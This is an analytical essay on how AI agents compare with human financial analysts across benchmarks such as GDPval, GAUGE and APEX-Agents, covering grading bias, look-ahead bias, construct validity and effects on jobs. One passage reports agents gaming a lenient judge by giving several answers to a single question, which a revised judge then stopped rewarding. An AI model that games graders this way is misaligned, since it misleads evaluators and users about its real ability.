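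But it is not specific to financial analysts. The new scores are averages over all 44 occupations, including lawyers and nurses, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that results varied widely between occupations. The public set that experts graded has only five tasks for each occupation. With three samples from the model for each task and three graders for each sample, that makes 45 comparisons for analysts, all on the same five tasks. Spreadsheets don't seem to have been a particular weakness, since The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that Opus 4.1 won 45% of comparisons involving Excel files and only 14% of those involving plain text.

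GPT-5.4 won or tied against professionals 83.0% of the time on GDPval, but it beat the professional on only three of ten FrontierFinance tasks, and bankers rated none of the BankerToolBench deliverables they saw from GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 as ready to send. Task length explains some of this difference. Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates fell as tasks got longer. The median task in GDPval's public set takes a professional five hours, and FrontierFinance's tasks took more than three times as long.

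The grading method probably matters too. Layout can sway an expert who has to choose between two files, and Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance. A rubric makes the grader check the formulas, which the bankers in the BankerToolBench study often forgot to do when they only compared files.

A preference also doesn't show whether either file is good enough. Graders may prefer a file that still needs two hours of repairs, or reject one that is usable. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, the most common rating was acceptable but worse than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In another 23%, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version. These choices are subjective, and two human graders agreed only 71% of the time.

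More recent announcements have moved away from human graders. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (July 2026) gives results on GDPval-AA v2, in which a panel of language models picks the winner, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Results are Elo ratings, as used in chess, with human experts' work set at about 1,000. Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760 and GPT-5.6 Sol 1,748. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of about 750 points means winning about 99% of the time.

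A bank shouldn't take that figure literally. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating was 962, slightly below the human level, although it had won or tied 67.3% of comparisons on the original GDPval. Those results are consistent only if nearly half of all the original comparisons were ties, so the two versions probably measure different things. Given what happened with FrontierFinance's judge, ratings assigned by language models are better evidence of how the rated models compare with one another than of how far they are ahead of people. OpenAI's September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes no GDPval score from either version.

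### A rubric drawn from the human's answer

The choice of rubric can also decide the result in advance. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Alibaba Cloud, compared three agents with practitioners on 20 tasks from 20 financial jobs in China, such as writing a fund's quarterly report. The human entries were real professional documents from public sources, and each task used one of them as a reference answer.

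One way to grade such a task is to turn the reference answer into a list of criteria. If an analyst's report compares a company with five rivals and tests three interest-rate scenarios, the rubric requires five rivals and three interest-rate scenarios, so the analyst's report passes automatically. An agent that chose four better-chosen rivals and tested exchange rates instead would lose marks, though an investor might prefer its report. Wang and colleagues call a human victory under this kind of rubric "close to tautological" and don't use such rubrics for their main results.

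The rubrics came from other professional documents of the same type. An equity research rubric, for instance, contains standards that recur across many analysts' reports, excluding the report being graded. Four language models from different companies then acted as judges.

| | Tasks won | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human document | 8 | 73.7 | 68.5 to 78.9 |
| Claude Code | 7 | 69.6 | 62.7 to 76.6 |
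| Codex | 3 | 70.3 | 64.4 to 76.2 |
| Qoder | 2 | 70.2 | 65.6 to 74.7 |

The human documents came first, winning eight of the 20 tasks, but that lead is too small to be conclusive with so few tasks. If all four entrants were equally good and each had a one-in-four chance of winning any task, one chosen in advance would win eight or more about 10% of the time. Any exact tie also counted as a win for the human documents. The agents won the other 12 tasks between them, but a bank could benefit from this only if it knew which agent to use for each task. Claude Code had the lowest average but won seven tasks, so it was evidently excellent at some and poor at others.

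The fairer rubric is still biased towards convention. It gives credit for what most professionals put in their documents, but a report can include all of that and still be wrong. Humans led on structure, data accuracy, compliance and presentation, while Qoder led on analytical depth and risk disclosure. No practitioner checked the judges' grades, which is a serious gap in a study of professional quality. I trust the finding that the entrants were close more than I trust their ranking.

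### Comparing forecasts with what happened

Researchers can check forecasts against actual events instead of a rubric. Good results on spreadsheet tasks don't guarantee good forecasts.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a JPMorganChase study, compared 100 equity research reports by professional analysts at two firms with reports by four commercial research agents from 2025. The reports covered 25 large American companies. GPT-5 graded the writing and analysis on a scale from 1 to 4. Reports from Firm A, the firm whose results the paper presents in most detail, averaged 2.84, compared with 2.31 for the best agent, Google's Gemini. The analysts' biggest advantages were in coherence and depth.

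For the companies' financial results, Haque and colleagues measured the error as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the actual figure. If an analyst forecasts revenue of 110 and actual revenue is 100, the error is 10 / 105, or 9.5%.

| Average error (%) | Firm A's analysts | Best agent for that item |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.6 | 18.7 |
| Operating income | 5.3 | 16.8 |
| Net income | 7.4 | 14.3 |
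| Earnings per share | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| Free cash flow | 51.9 | 9.5 |

The analysts' overall error was 17.1%, close to the 17.5% of Grok, the most accurate agent. The analysts were much more accurate on almost every measure except free cash flow, the cash left after investment, where their error was very large. The simple average error on the other five measures, which include EBITDA, is 11.5% for the analysts and 18.1% for Grok.

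But some agents predicted share prices better than the analysts did. Six months after the analysts recommended buying or selling a share, its price had moved in the right direction 53% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 77% for OpenAI's agent. Perplexity's target prices were off by 19% on average, compared with 30% for the analysts. Haque and colleagues conclude that professionals still do better investment research. Their evidence supports that for the written analysis and the income statement, but not for picking shares.

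### When the model may have seen the outcome

Haque and colleagues generated the agents' reports in that study after the analysts had published theirs, and in some cases after the companies had announced their results, which gave the agents an advantage. They told the agents to use only information from before the analysts' publication date, and found that nearly all of the agents' citations were from before that date. But an agent can read a later article without citing it, and a language model can remember later events from its training data. This look-ahead bias may have inflated the agents' lead on share prices and reduced the analysts' lead on revenue and profit.

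Claims that language models predict better than analysts or the market often rest on backtests, in which a model predicts past events from old data. A model trained on text from 2023 may already have learned which companies did badly in 2021. *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (Caner, Capponi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature. It cites Didisheim and colleagues (2025), who found that this look-ahead bias was small in annual stock predictions and much larger over short intervals, and Li and colleagues (2025), who found that the models' advantage disappeared over longer periods and larger sets of shares.

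Removing company names and dates doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may still recognise a company from its figures. Lopez-Lira and colleagues (2026) found such masking inadequate. The reliable remedy is to test a model only on events after its training data ends. But a new model has almost no such events to predict, and by the time years of them have accumulated, the model is out of date.

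Caner and colleagues used an older model, ChatGPT-3.5, to help choose shares from the S&P 500 between October 2021 and April 2024, just after the model's training data ended in September 2021. One component of the system used each company's size, its price relative to its accounting value and its recent share performance. Another, an even older language model, FinBERT, classified news about the company as good or bad. The system normally kept only the shares that both components favoured, typically about 20, and a statistical method set how much to invest in each.

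Caner and colleagues measured the results by the Sharpe ratio, which here is the average annual return divided by its volatility. The system achieved 1.09, compared with 0.27 for the S&P 500. When they added human analysts' recommendations, the ratio fell to 0.11. They attribute the drop to the analysts' emotional and behavioural biases.

That explanation may be right, but the experiment also changed the voting rule. When only the two AI components voted, both had to agree on a share. Adding the analysts as a third voter meant that any two votes were enough, so a share could get in even if one of the AI components voted against it. The published figures imply that a portfolio based on the analysts' recommendations alone had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.27 (a return of 3.27% divided by volatility of 12%). The combination therefore did worse than either the analysts or the AI system alone, which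 suggests that the voting rule was at least part of the problem.

The numbers are also noisy, since a Sharpe ratio of 1.09 over 31 months of returns has a standard error of roughly 0.6. Caner and colleagues also chose each portfolio's weighting method after seeing which one had performed best over the same period. Most importantly for replacement, the study used the analysts' recommendations as a separate vote on which shares to buy. It did not test analysts checking an agent's workbook, so it is not evidence against human review.

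### Which professional should an agent have to match?

Whether an agent is good enough depends on whom the bank wants to replace, since one that matches a student may still be far behind a senior banker. If the bank plans to hire fewer graduates, the relevant comparison is with a first-year analyst, who is slow, makes mistakes and gets corrected. None of these studies tested people that junior. The FrontierFinance volunteers had at least two years of experience, and one of their ten workbooks still needed a complete rebuild, so an agent could presumably match a graduate with a score below 77%.

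A bank that wants no analyst to be responsible for the work has to hold the agent to a much higher standard. Clients normally receive work that several people have read and corrected, so the agent has to match the output of the whole team. The published documents in FinProBench and the research reports in Deep FinResearch Bench are closer to that standard than a volunteer's first draft is. Agents may therefore look worse against them than against one person's unreviewed work.

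A bank deciding how to organise its work today most needs to know how an agent compares with an analyst who uses one. Suppose an analyst working alone scores 77% in 18 hours, an agent alone scores 71% in one hour, and the two together score 82% in six. The agent would nearly match the unaided analyst, but the bank might still think the analyst's six hours were worth paying for. The figures for the pair are invented, because FrontierFinance barred its volunteers from using automation tools and the other studies of deliverables didn't test such pairs either. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time experts could save by trying a model first, but they calculated this from separate measurements instead of observing experts doing it.

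Larger samples would help, but they take a long time to collect. Krumdick and colleagues would have needed about 50 tasks to estimate a gap like GPT-5.4's to within three points either way, which is more than 900 hours of modelling even with only one professional per task. One professional per task also isn't enough to distinguish a difficult task from a weak analyst. GAUGE, a benchmark of financial judgement, has 55 human participants, but none of the studies of complete workbooks has a comparable number.

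The agents keep improving, while the human scores are fixed. GPT-5.4 was already within about six points of professionals with a few years of experience, and newer models do far better on the Excel Modeling Benchmark than Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of GPT-5.4's rivals at the time. I would expect the best agents of December 2026 to match or beat the FrontierFinance volunteers' average score if the same experts graded them. That would be the rough parity needed to cut junior posts. But a bank that wants to send out models no analyst has read would need an agent that matches its reviewed work, and a first draft by an analyst with two to five years of experience is a poor guide to the quality of that work.

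## Financial judgement: where competent analysts disagree and agents fall short

An agent could match an analyst's average score and still leave the hardest decisions to someone else. These are the judgements that the request doesn't settle, such as how fast sales will grow, what profit margin the company can sustain and how risky it is.

Much of a financial model has one right answer that a program can check. Last year's revenue is whatever the company reported, and assets have to equal liabilities plus equity. But competent analysts will enter different sales forecasts for 2030, which a program can't check in the same way. A benchmark with a single answer key has to mark one forecast right and the others wrong. GAUGE, the benchmark Lu, Li and colleagues introduced in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, is an attempt to grade judgement without a single answer key.

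### Analysts graded against one another

Lu and colleagues first measured how much analysts disagree. They took 137 valuation workbooks by practising analysts, covering 65 companies with two or three models each. They graded each workbook using another analyst's model of the same company as the answer key. The score was the share of up to nine figures that fell within a set tolerance, such as 5% for revenue, 10% for the share price and half a percentage point for WACC. Enough figures were available to calculate a score in 108 comparisons.

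The median score was 0.33, so a typical professional would fail two-thirds of another professional's test. Even when every tolerance was made four times as wide, a third of the comparisons scored below 0.70.

| Figure | Comparisons within tolerance |
|---|---|
| Risk-free rate | 66% |
| Next year's revenue | 47% |
| Equity risk premium | 42% |
| Tax rate | 32% |
| Beta | 27% |
| Terminal growth | 27% |
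| Share price | 24% |
| WACC | 13% |

Analysts agree most about the risk-free rate, the return on safe government bonds, because they can look it up, and least about the weighted average cost of capital (WACC), which combines several estimates. The median gap between two analysts was 1.47 percentage points for WACC and 25% for their share price estimates.

Some of this disagreement has causes other than judgement. The analysts worked at different times and for different purposes, and some were presumably better than others. When Lu and colleagues compared only models built from the same fiscal year's data, the median score was still 0.33, but interest rates and share prices can move a lot within a year, so timing may still explain part of the disagreement.

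In *Resolving Estimation Ambiguity*, Décaire, Sosyura and Wittry (2024) found almost the same gap between analysts who covered the same company at the same time, so timing can't explain it. In a sample of over 40,000 valuation models from brokers' reports, these analysts' WACCs differed by 140 basis points on average.

Nearly all of these analysts used the same formula, the capital asset pricing model, for the return that shareholders require:

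cost of equity = risk-free rate + beta × equity risk premium

Beta measures how strongly a share moves with the market, and the equity risk premium is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds. Analysts estimate beta from past share prices, but some use two years of data and others five. Their estimates of the premium also vary. In a typical year, the middle half of estimates ran from 5% to 6.4%. With a risk-free rate of 4% and a beta of 1.1, that difference alone raises the cost of equity from 9.5% to 11%.

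Many of these choices are habits. Over 80% of the analysts each used the same number of years to estimate beta in every report they wrote, and they tended to keep that number when they changed employers. An answer key written by one analyst therefore partly tests whether an agent shares that analyst's habits.

### What a gap of 1.47 points does to a valuation

In the earlier terminal value example, next year's cash flow was 100, growth was 2% and a WACC of 8% gave a value of 1,667. If another analyst chooses a WACC that is 1.47 points higher, the value is:

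100 / (0.0947 − 0.02) = 1,339

That is about 20% less. The present value of the terminal value falls further, by 25% from 1,134 to 852, because the analyst also uses the higher rate to discount it over five years. Debt makes the percentage loss larger still for shareholders. If the company owes 300, and we ignore the cash from the first five years, the value left for them falls from 834 to 552, or by about a third.

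*Valuation Fundamentals* (Décaire and Graham, 2024) examined 78,509 analyst reports and found that terminal value averaged 71% of the total valuation. Analysts typically assumed terminal growth of between 1.5% and 3%. With a WACC of 8% and a cash flow of 100, those two rates give terminal values of 1,538 and 2,000. Two analysts could therefore agree on the discount rate and every figure for the next five years, and still be 30% apart on the terminal value.

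Analysts can disagree even more about the cash flows. When Michael Dell and a private equity firm bought the computer maker Dell for $13.75 a share, some shareholders went to court in Delaware to argue that their shares were worth more. Experts for both sides used a DCF. According to the valuation firm Kroll (2016), the shareholders' expert valued the shares at $28.61 each and the company's expert at $12.68. MPI, another valuation firm, attributes most of the gap to the different cash flow projections the experts used.

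The trial judge then built a third DCF, which gave $17.62. The Delaware Supreme Court found that the judge had been wrong to rely on that figure alone, giving no weight to the share price or the deal price, according to Justia's *Dell, Inc. v. Magnetar Global Event Driven Master Fund Ltd, et al*. Experts hired by opposing sides have reason to disagree, so the gap is not typical. But a benchmark that used either expert's model as its answer key would have marked both the other expert and the judge wrong.

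An answer key can also be wrong. Green, Hand and Zhang (2016), in *Errors and questionable judgments in analysts' DCF models*, examined 120 DCF models from American brokers' reports and estimated a median of three errors and four questionable judgements per model. Correcting a major error changed the average valuation by between −2% and 14%. *Finance AI benchmarks are misleading*, a post on the blog The Agentic Analyst, reports problems in 12% of the public questions in BigFinanceBench, a benchmark of financial research questions. In one reference answer, a fund's managers were paid more than the fund had earned.

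### How GAUGE grades judgement

GAUGE draws on 1,001 workbooks that analysts built for commercial work, and uses 196 of the companies in them as tasks. For each task, the agent receives three years of the company's financial statements and any guidance its managers have published. It must produce a workbook with five years of forecasts and a valuation, a short investment memo, and a file that gives a source for every key assumption.

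GAUGE has 56 possible checks, but some don't apply to every company. For example, it doesn't require a WACC for a bank, because banks treat debt as raw material for their business.

| Grading method | Number of checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 29 | The balance sheet balances in every forecast year |
| Automated judge | 23 | The sales forecast follows from prices and volumes |
| Numerical rule | 4 | The WACC is within the range that professionals use |

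The automated judge is Claude Opus 4.8, which votes five times on each check. It matched the consensus of three experts on 86.7% of audited cases, while the experts agreed with one another on 89.4%. Agreement was lower for valuation, at 82.9%.

An agent's WACC gets full credit if it falls within two ranges. The first extends 3.74 percentage points either side of the WACC in a professional's model of the same company, because nine in ten pairs of analysts differ by no more than that. The second covers the middle 80% of WACCs that analysts used in the same industry. A near miss gets partial credit. If the professional used 8% and the industry range is 7% to 11%, any WACC from 7% to 11% gets full credit and anything from 5% to 13% gets at least partial credit.

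Such a range is generous. In the example with 2% growth, WACCs of 7% and 11% both get full credit, although they give terminal values of 2,000 and 1,111. Lu and colleagues tested the industry ranges by shifting professionals' WACCs up or down by about three points, and only 58% of the altered figures fell outside the ranges. GAUGE will therefore often give credit for a poor discount rate, although it can catch an absurd one.

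GAUGE also still relies in part on a single answer key. Its check on profit margins compares the agent's forecast with one analyst's, and its check on valuation multiples, such as the price-to-earnings ratio, accepts figures within 20% of one analyst's.

The scoring penalises mechanical failures much more heavily. Eight gates can cap the whole score, for example at 40 if the balance sheet doesn't balance, at 50 if more than a tenth of the forecast cells are hard-coded, and at 35 if a forecast uses information from after its cut-off date. A DeepSeek agent's workbook for Verizon shows why. It met 24 of the 25 criteria that the coded scorecard applied to it, missing only the one for the balance sheet, which was out by more than a fifth of total assets in every forecast year and by $96 billion in the last. The workbook had a tab of checks that would have displayed "FAIL" five times if the agent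 had recalculated the file, but it never did. The gate reduced the workbook's score from about 70 to 40.

### Seniors, juniors, students and agents

Lu and colleagues gave the same tasks to 55 people, three tasks each, and 48 of the tasks to 24 agents. Their results for the people and the three best agents were:

| | Overall score | Construction checks passed | Judgement checks passed | Finished workbooks that failed a gate |
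|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 senior analysts | 88.3 | 92.5% | 88.9% | 17% |
| 18 junior analysts | 66.0 | 85.8% | 59.1% | 55% |
| 25 finance students | 43.2 | 65.7% | 45.2% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.4 | 93% | 78% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.6 | 92% | 68% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5 | 86% | 73% | 46% |

Fable 5 scored higher overall than the average student but lower than every senior and 15 of the 18 juniors. All 24 agents passed a larger share of the construction checks than of the judgement checks, with a median gap of 26 points. Lu and colleagues conclude that the agents' judgement has lagged well behind their skill at constructing workbooks.

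But the overall human scores don't fit the published scoring rules. Each check earns 0 points for a fail, 60 for a pass and 100 for excellent work. More than half of the checks are coded, and these have no excellent level because they test yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a balance sheet balances. Under the published averaging method, a flawless workbook for an ordinary company would score about 79. Exemptions for unusual companies could raise that to about 85 at most, yet the seniors averaged 88.3. Either the human workbooks were scored differently or the published description of the scoring is wrong, so the 35-point gap between the seniors and Fable 5 is not reliable.

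The pass rates are safer to compare, since they don't depend on how many points excellent work earns, and the agents do much better on them. Fable 5 passed 78% of the judgement checks, compared with 59% for the juniors and 89% for the seniors. All 24 agents together passed 81% of the construction checks and 56% of the judgement checks, close to the juniors' 86% and 59%. The juniors' own gap between construction and judgement was 26.7 points, so the agents' gap of 26 points is what one would expect from people early in their careers. However, a pass rate counts adequate work the same as excellent work, and the juniors may have produced more excellent work.

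The judgement category is also broader than its name suggests. It includes ten coded checks, such as whether the agent copied the historical income statement correctly and whether the DCF has a terminal value. Agents passed the category's check on the definition of free cash flow 98% of the time. Their pass rates on real decisions about a company may therefore be lower than the category's average.

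On these figures, a bank can't rely on an agent's judgement in place of a responsible analyst's. This is a smaller problem for a bank that only wants to employ fewer juniors, because juniors don't supply much of this judgement either, and their seniors are used to correcting them.

### Where the agents' judgement is weak

The agents did worst when they had to adapt a standard method to a particular company. Of the workbooks that needed to separate spending that maintains a business from spending that expands it, only 2% did. The distinction matters because a company can stop expanding and keep the cash, but it can't put off repairs to its factories for long.

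Only 9% tested how changes in the business, such as in its prices or sales volumes, would affect the valuation. The best agent's workbook for the industrial company Emerson Electric is typical. It balanced, triggered no gates and valued the shares at $99.13, which was 27% below the market price. Its sensitivity table varied only the WACC and terminal growth, so a reader couldn't see how the valuation would change if Emerson's customers ordered less equipment. The judge gave that check a zero in all five votes. Lu and colleagues say the agent copied the table from an example in the task prompt, so the prompt may be partly to blame.

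Haque and colleagues noticed a similar weakness in the agents' investment reports. The professionals discussed what could go right or wrong for a company and how it would affect the valuation. Some also wanted a bigger discount before recommending a share that was harder to value. The price had to be 18% below their estimate when uncertainty was low and 38% below when it was high. The agents' reports had no comparable analysis.

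In GAUGE, 40% of the agents' WACCs were round numbers (multiples of half a percentage point), compared with 12% in a sample of professional workbooks. This suggests that the agents often picked a plausible rate instead of calculating one. However, the professionals could look up market data, while the agents had no share price history from which to estimate a beta. Rounding to the nearest half point also changes a WACC by at most a quarter of a point, which is small compared with the typical gap between two analysts. When companies were ranked by WACC, the agents agreed with the professionals about as much as the professionals agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.42 and 0.38 respectively.

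Lu and colleagues also tried to fix this weakness by fine-tuning a model on 146 successful runs, which they then tested on 15 tasks. Its valuation score rose by 8.4 points, its assumptions score fell by 4.9, and its overall score hardly changed. The gains were mostly on figures that GAUGE compares with those of professionals, so the model seems to have learned what a normal WACC looks like without getting better at justifying one.

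This is weak evidence that training can't close the gap. Lu and colleagues used the coded checks to select the 146 runs, which came from Claude Opus 4.8, a model that passed only 68% of the judgement checks itself. Training on an agent's most mechanically sound work is unlikely to teach judgement. Training on senior analysts' reasoning might do better, but the experiment didn't try it.

### Was the test fair to the agents?

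People had no time limit, and the median attempt took between 200 and 273 minutes, depending on the group. Agents had 30 minutes. This limit hurt some of the slower agents, and Doubao 2.1-pro produced a valid workbook on only a quarter of its tasks. It probably didn't hurt the leaders, since Fable 5 typically finished in about eight minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol in about three. Neither people nor agents had internet access, which doesn't obviously favour either side but makes the test less like the job, where an analyst who is unsure about a discount rate can look up what others use.

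More seriously, Lu and colleagues turned off extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it acts, for most of the agents because their connection to the models cut off responses that took too long. The setting didn't work with Fable 5, which kept its default of letting the model decide how much to think. This could explain part of its lead, and other agents might well make better assumptions with thinking turned on, as a bank would normally have it.

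Each agent also attempted each task only once. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), a study of agents that predict futures markets, found that the same model with the same prompt took a different approach on every run and sometimes interpreted the problem differently. One run per task is therefore poor evidence of how an agent would value any particular company. The lack of repeat runs matters less for the gap between construction and judgement, which appeared in all 24 agents over dozens of tasks.

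Some critics will object that GAUGE rewards convention. An agent that correctly saw unusual risk in a company might choose a WACC outside the professional range and lose marks even though its judgement was right. Green and colleagues found errors in brokers' models, so some of the figures that define the range are probably mistakes. But Décaire and Graham found that analysts' discount rates were unbiased predictors of the following year's returns, so the professionals' figures are informative.

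The objection also affects few of the marks. The WACC check is worth at most 2.5 points out of 100 for an ordinary company, and the three checks that compare an agent's figures with professional ones are worth about six points in total. Most of the judgement checks test whether the agent has a reason for its numbers, and an unconventional analyst could pass those.

*Hedge-Bench* (Cho, Huang and colleagues, 2026) records how hedge fund analysts reasoned through 102 real tasks and, instead of using ranges, grades agents on whether they reach the same verified steps. This comes closer to testing the reasoning behind a number. But two good analysts can also reason differently about the same company, so the answer-key problem may also apply to reasoning steps.

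GAUGE's results date from July 2026, and there seem to be no published scores for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The closest recent figures are for *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which has 101 spreadsheet tasks, including valuations. Snorkel AI lists a pass rate of 15.8% for OpenAI's Astra and 7.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, but these rates don't separate errors of judgement from errors of construction. Fable 5 was only 11 points behind the senior analysts on GAUGE's judgement checks, so a newer model with thinking switched on could plausibly catch up with them. Its assumptions would then be ones that experienced analysts consider reasonable, but reasonable assumptions can still lead to very different prices, as the Dell case shows.

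## From doing the tasks to doing the job

Even if an agent chose its assumptions as well as a senior analyst, a benchmark would show this only for the tasks it included. The coverage premise is that those tasks make up the job. Whether they do is a question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about what the test's designers want to measure. Fifty DCF tasks might be excellent evidence that an agent can build DCFs but poor evidence that it can do an analyst's job.

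Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences, none later than 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only about half came with evidence of their validity. About 12% took all their questions from the easiest datasets to get. The finance benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 are much better, since finance professionals wrote the tasks. But each covers a different part of the job, and some cover a rather small part.

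### Where the tasks come from

Like BankerToolBench, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) began with a survey. Its respondents included 58 financial and investment analysts. Teams of professionals then played partners, associates and clients in ten simulated banking projects, spending five to ten days on each. They produced an average of 172 files per project, including emails, spreadsheets and documents, and wrote 160 tasks that an agent can solve by navigating those files.

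Most of these tasks are short. The experts estimated that a professional would need 1.36 hours on average for a banking task, which may be too high. When other experts did a fifth of the whole benchmark from scratch, which also includes legal and consulting tasks, they took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70. Only 27 of the 160 banking tasks require a file as output, and the rest require only a message, often a single number. In one sample task, the agent has to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio using the share price from a DCF already in the project's files.

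The mix of tasks also differs from the work the analysts said they did. They reported spending 13.6% of their core working time on research and 11.9% on preparing and giving presentations. But Vidgen and colleagues classify only three of the 160 tasks as market or sector research, and have no category for presentations. Nearly three-quarters of the tasks are DCFs, sensitivity analyses and other valuation work.

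Task writers could also test their drafts on leading models and make them harder. This keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but it means a score of 70% is not an estimate of the share of a banker's tasks that an agent could do. Agents may do better on ordinary tasks.

The Vals Finance Agent benchmark tests research rather than modelling. Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu (2025), in *Finance Agent Benchmark*, worked with seven finance experts to define nine categories of question about public companies, and collected 537 questions. Experts took an average of 16.8 minutes per question. A typical question is how much the number of shares Netflix bought back changed between the last quarters of 2023 and 2024. According to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, research on company filings is the one core task that nearly all analysts share. That's a sensible reason to test it, but it doesn't show that such research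 is a large part of any analyst's job.

The current version, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, has 927 harder questions, each of which must have a single correct answer. This makes the grading more reliable but excludes questions on which competent analysts disagree. In June 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.86%. The best models scored above 70% on summarising filings and analysing earnings, but none scored more than about 23% on financial modelling, even though that category requires only a written answer, not a working spreadsheet.

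In August 2026, the company Samaya AI published a third kind of benchmark, also called FrontierFinance but unrelated to Krumdick and colleagues' test of financial models. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) divided an investor's research into six kinds of work, such as extracting financial data, following earnings announcements and looking for new investments. They chose 220 requests that cover all six. One of the hardest is to find large biotech companies with late-stage trial results due in 2025 and rank them by how much analysts' price targets differ.

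This is a broader sample of research than Vals AI's, and it includes types of work that agents do less well. The best systems scored only 33% on finding investments and 39% on studying sectors and the wider economy, compared with 56.0% for the best system overall. But Zhang and colleagues excluded predictions, so an agent could get full marks without forecasting a company's sales. They also limited the evidence to public sources, and about 74% of the grading criteria check whether an answer contains a particular fact.

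Samaya's own system scored 56.0%. Claude Fable 5, running in an open-source harness, came next with 49.2%. Samaya wrote more than 4,500 such requests and kept most of the unpublished ones for internal development and future releases, so its system may have had an advantage on questions of this type.

| Benchmark | Typical task | Time for a person | What the agent delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankerToolBench | Build a financial model or a pitchbook | 5 hours | Files, often several |
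| APEX-Agents, banking | Calculate or update a figure using a project's files | 1.4 hours | Usually a message, a file in 17% of tasks |
| Vals Finance Agent, original version | Answer a question about company filings | 17 minutes | A written answer |
| FrontierFinance, August 2026 | Research a company, sector or investment idea | Not published | A written report |

### How much of the week the tests cover

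The analysts in Vidgen and colleagues' survey spent 47.2% of their time on core activities. Meetings took 14.7%, other communication 13.5%, administration 10.4% and learning 8.3%, and the analysts described the remaining 6% as non-productive. Financial modelling was the largest core activity, but it took up only 23.5% of core time, or roughly 11% of the working week (0.235 × 0.472). Modelling, research, data analysis and presentations together took up roughly 29% of the week.

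These figures probably understate how much of a junior's work agents could take over. Survey respondents averaged 10.8 years of experience across the three professions, and experienced people tend to delegate modelling. They also estimated their time from memory. Lau and colleagues write that junior bankers often work 100-hour weeks dominated by analytical tasks. A first-year analyst could plausibly spend 60% of the week on the kinds of work the benchmarks test.

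The four benchmarks leave out a lot of what happens in the rest of an analyst's week. In all four, the agent gets a single request that never changes. In practice, a senior banker reads the first draft, changes the purchase price, removes a company from the comparison and wants a new version by the morning. The analyst has to change one part of the model without breaking another, and remember why the team made its earlier choices.

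An analyst who doesn't know whether the team uses the mean or the median of a set of valuations can also ask someone. The standard instructions in the original APEX-Agents told agents they could not ask for help or clarification. In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) describe a revised version that is closer to office life, with 80 tasks for each profession. They hid team preferences like this in emails and other files, and told the agents to look for them. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the project's communications on 93.1% of its runs. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on only about 15%, but they scored considerably higher when they did.

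The revision also fixed a validity problem. Some agents had learned to give several answers to the same question, and the old judge gave them credit if one was right, although a banker usually has to pick one. With the new tasks and a judge that gives no credit for hedging, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score across the three professions, at 68.6%. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, completing 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts.

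Teamwork is harder to simulate. *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025) gave an agent simulated colleagues to message, a client database and a shared file store. The agent had to do 12 tasks typical of a wealth manager's assistant, each with either loose or detailed instructions. It had less trouble with the arithmetic than with finding the right files, saving the results in the right place and delivering them. Detailed instructions generally helped. Milsom mainly tested a single agent setup, with invented clients. Today's agents are presumably better at finding, saving and delivering files, but handling a human colleague's vague or wrong answer is a different problem.

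The tests leave out confidential information for practical reasons. Lau and colleagues used standard data sources instead of live deals so that other researchers could repeat their tests. In a real sale, much of the important information is private, such as the seller's internal forecasts or the reason a rival bidder dropped out, and a bank has to control which of its own staff can see it. The tests also lack clients. One of the professionals on each APEX-Agents project played the client, but the agents see only the files from those conversations. No test can hold an agent accountable for its valuation if the buyer overpays.

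Some of the untested time exists only because people do the work, so not all of these omissions count against the agents. An agent doesn't need to spend 8% of its week on learning, and a team with fewer people needs fewer meetings to keep everyone informed. Some administration may be easier to automate than a buyout model. A bank can also redesign the job so that agents build the models and a smaller group of people deal with the clients. Taken literally, the coverage premise is false. A bank that wanted to do without responsible analysts would need another way to get the untested work done, but a bank that wants fewer analysts only has to save enough hours and not fill them with new work.

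### Why fewer hours may not mean fewer jobs

Economists often describe a job as a bundle of tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the same amount of work requires fewer people. But the work also becomes cheaper, so customers may want more of it, and people still have to do the tasks that the machine can't. Which effect is larger depends on how many hours the machine saves and how strongly demand responds to the lower price.

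Suppose a bank's ten analysts each work 50 hours a week, or 500 hours in total. With an agent, they do the work that takes up 60% of those hours three times as fast, including the time they spend checking its output. That work now takes 100 hours instead of 300, and the other 200 hours don't change, so the total falls by 40% to 300 hours. The number of analysts the bank needs depends on how much more work it wants done.

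| Growth in the amount of work | Hours needed | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 6 |
| One-third | 400 | 8 |
| Two-thirds | 500 | 10 |
| Double | 600 | 12 |

The bank could also keep all ten analysts and let them work 30 hours each. The industry's 100-hour weeks make this option more plausible, and the first benefit might be more sleep for junior staff.

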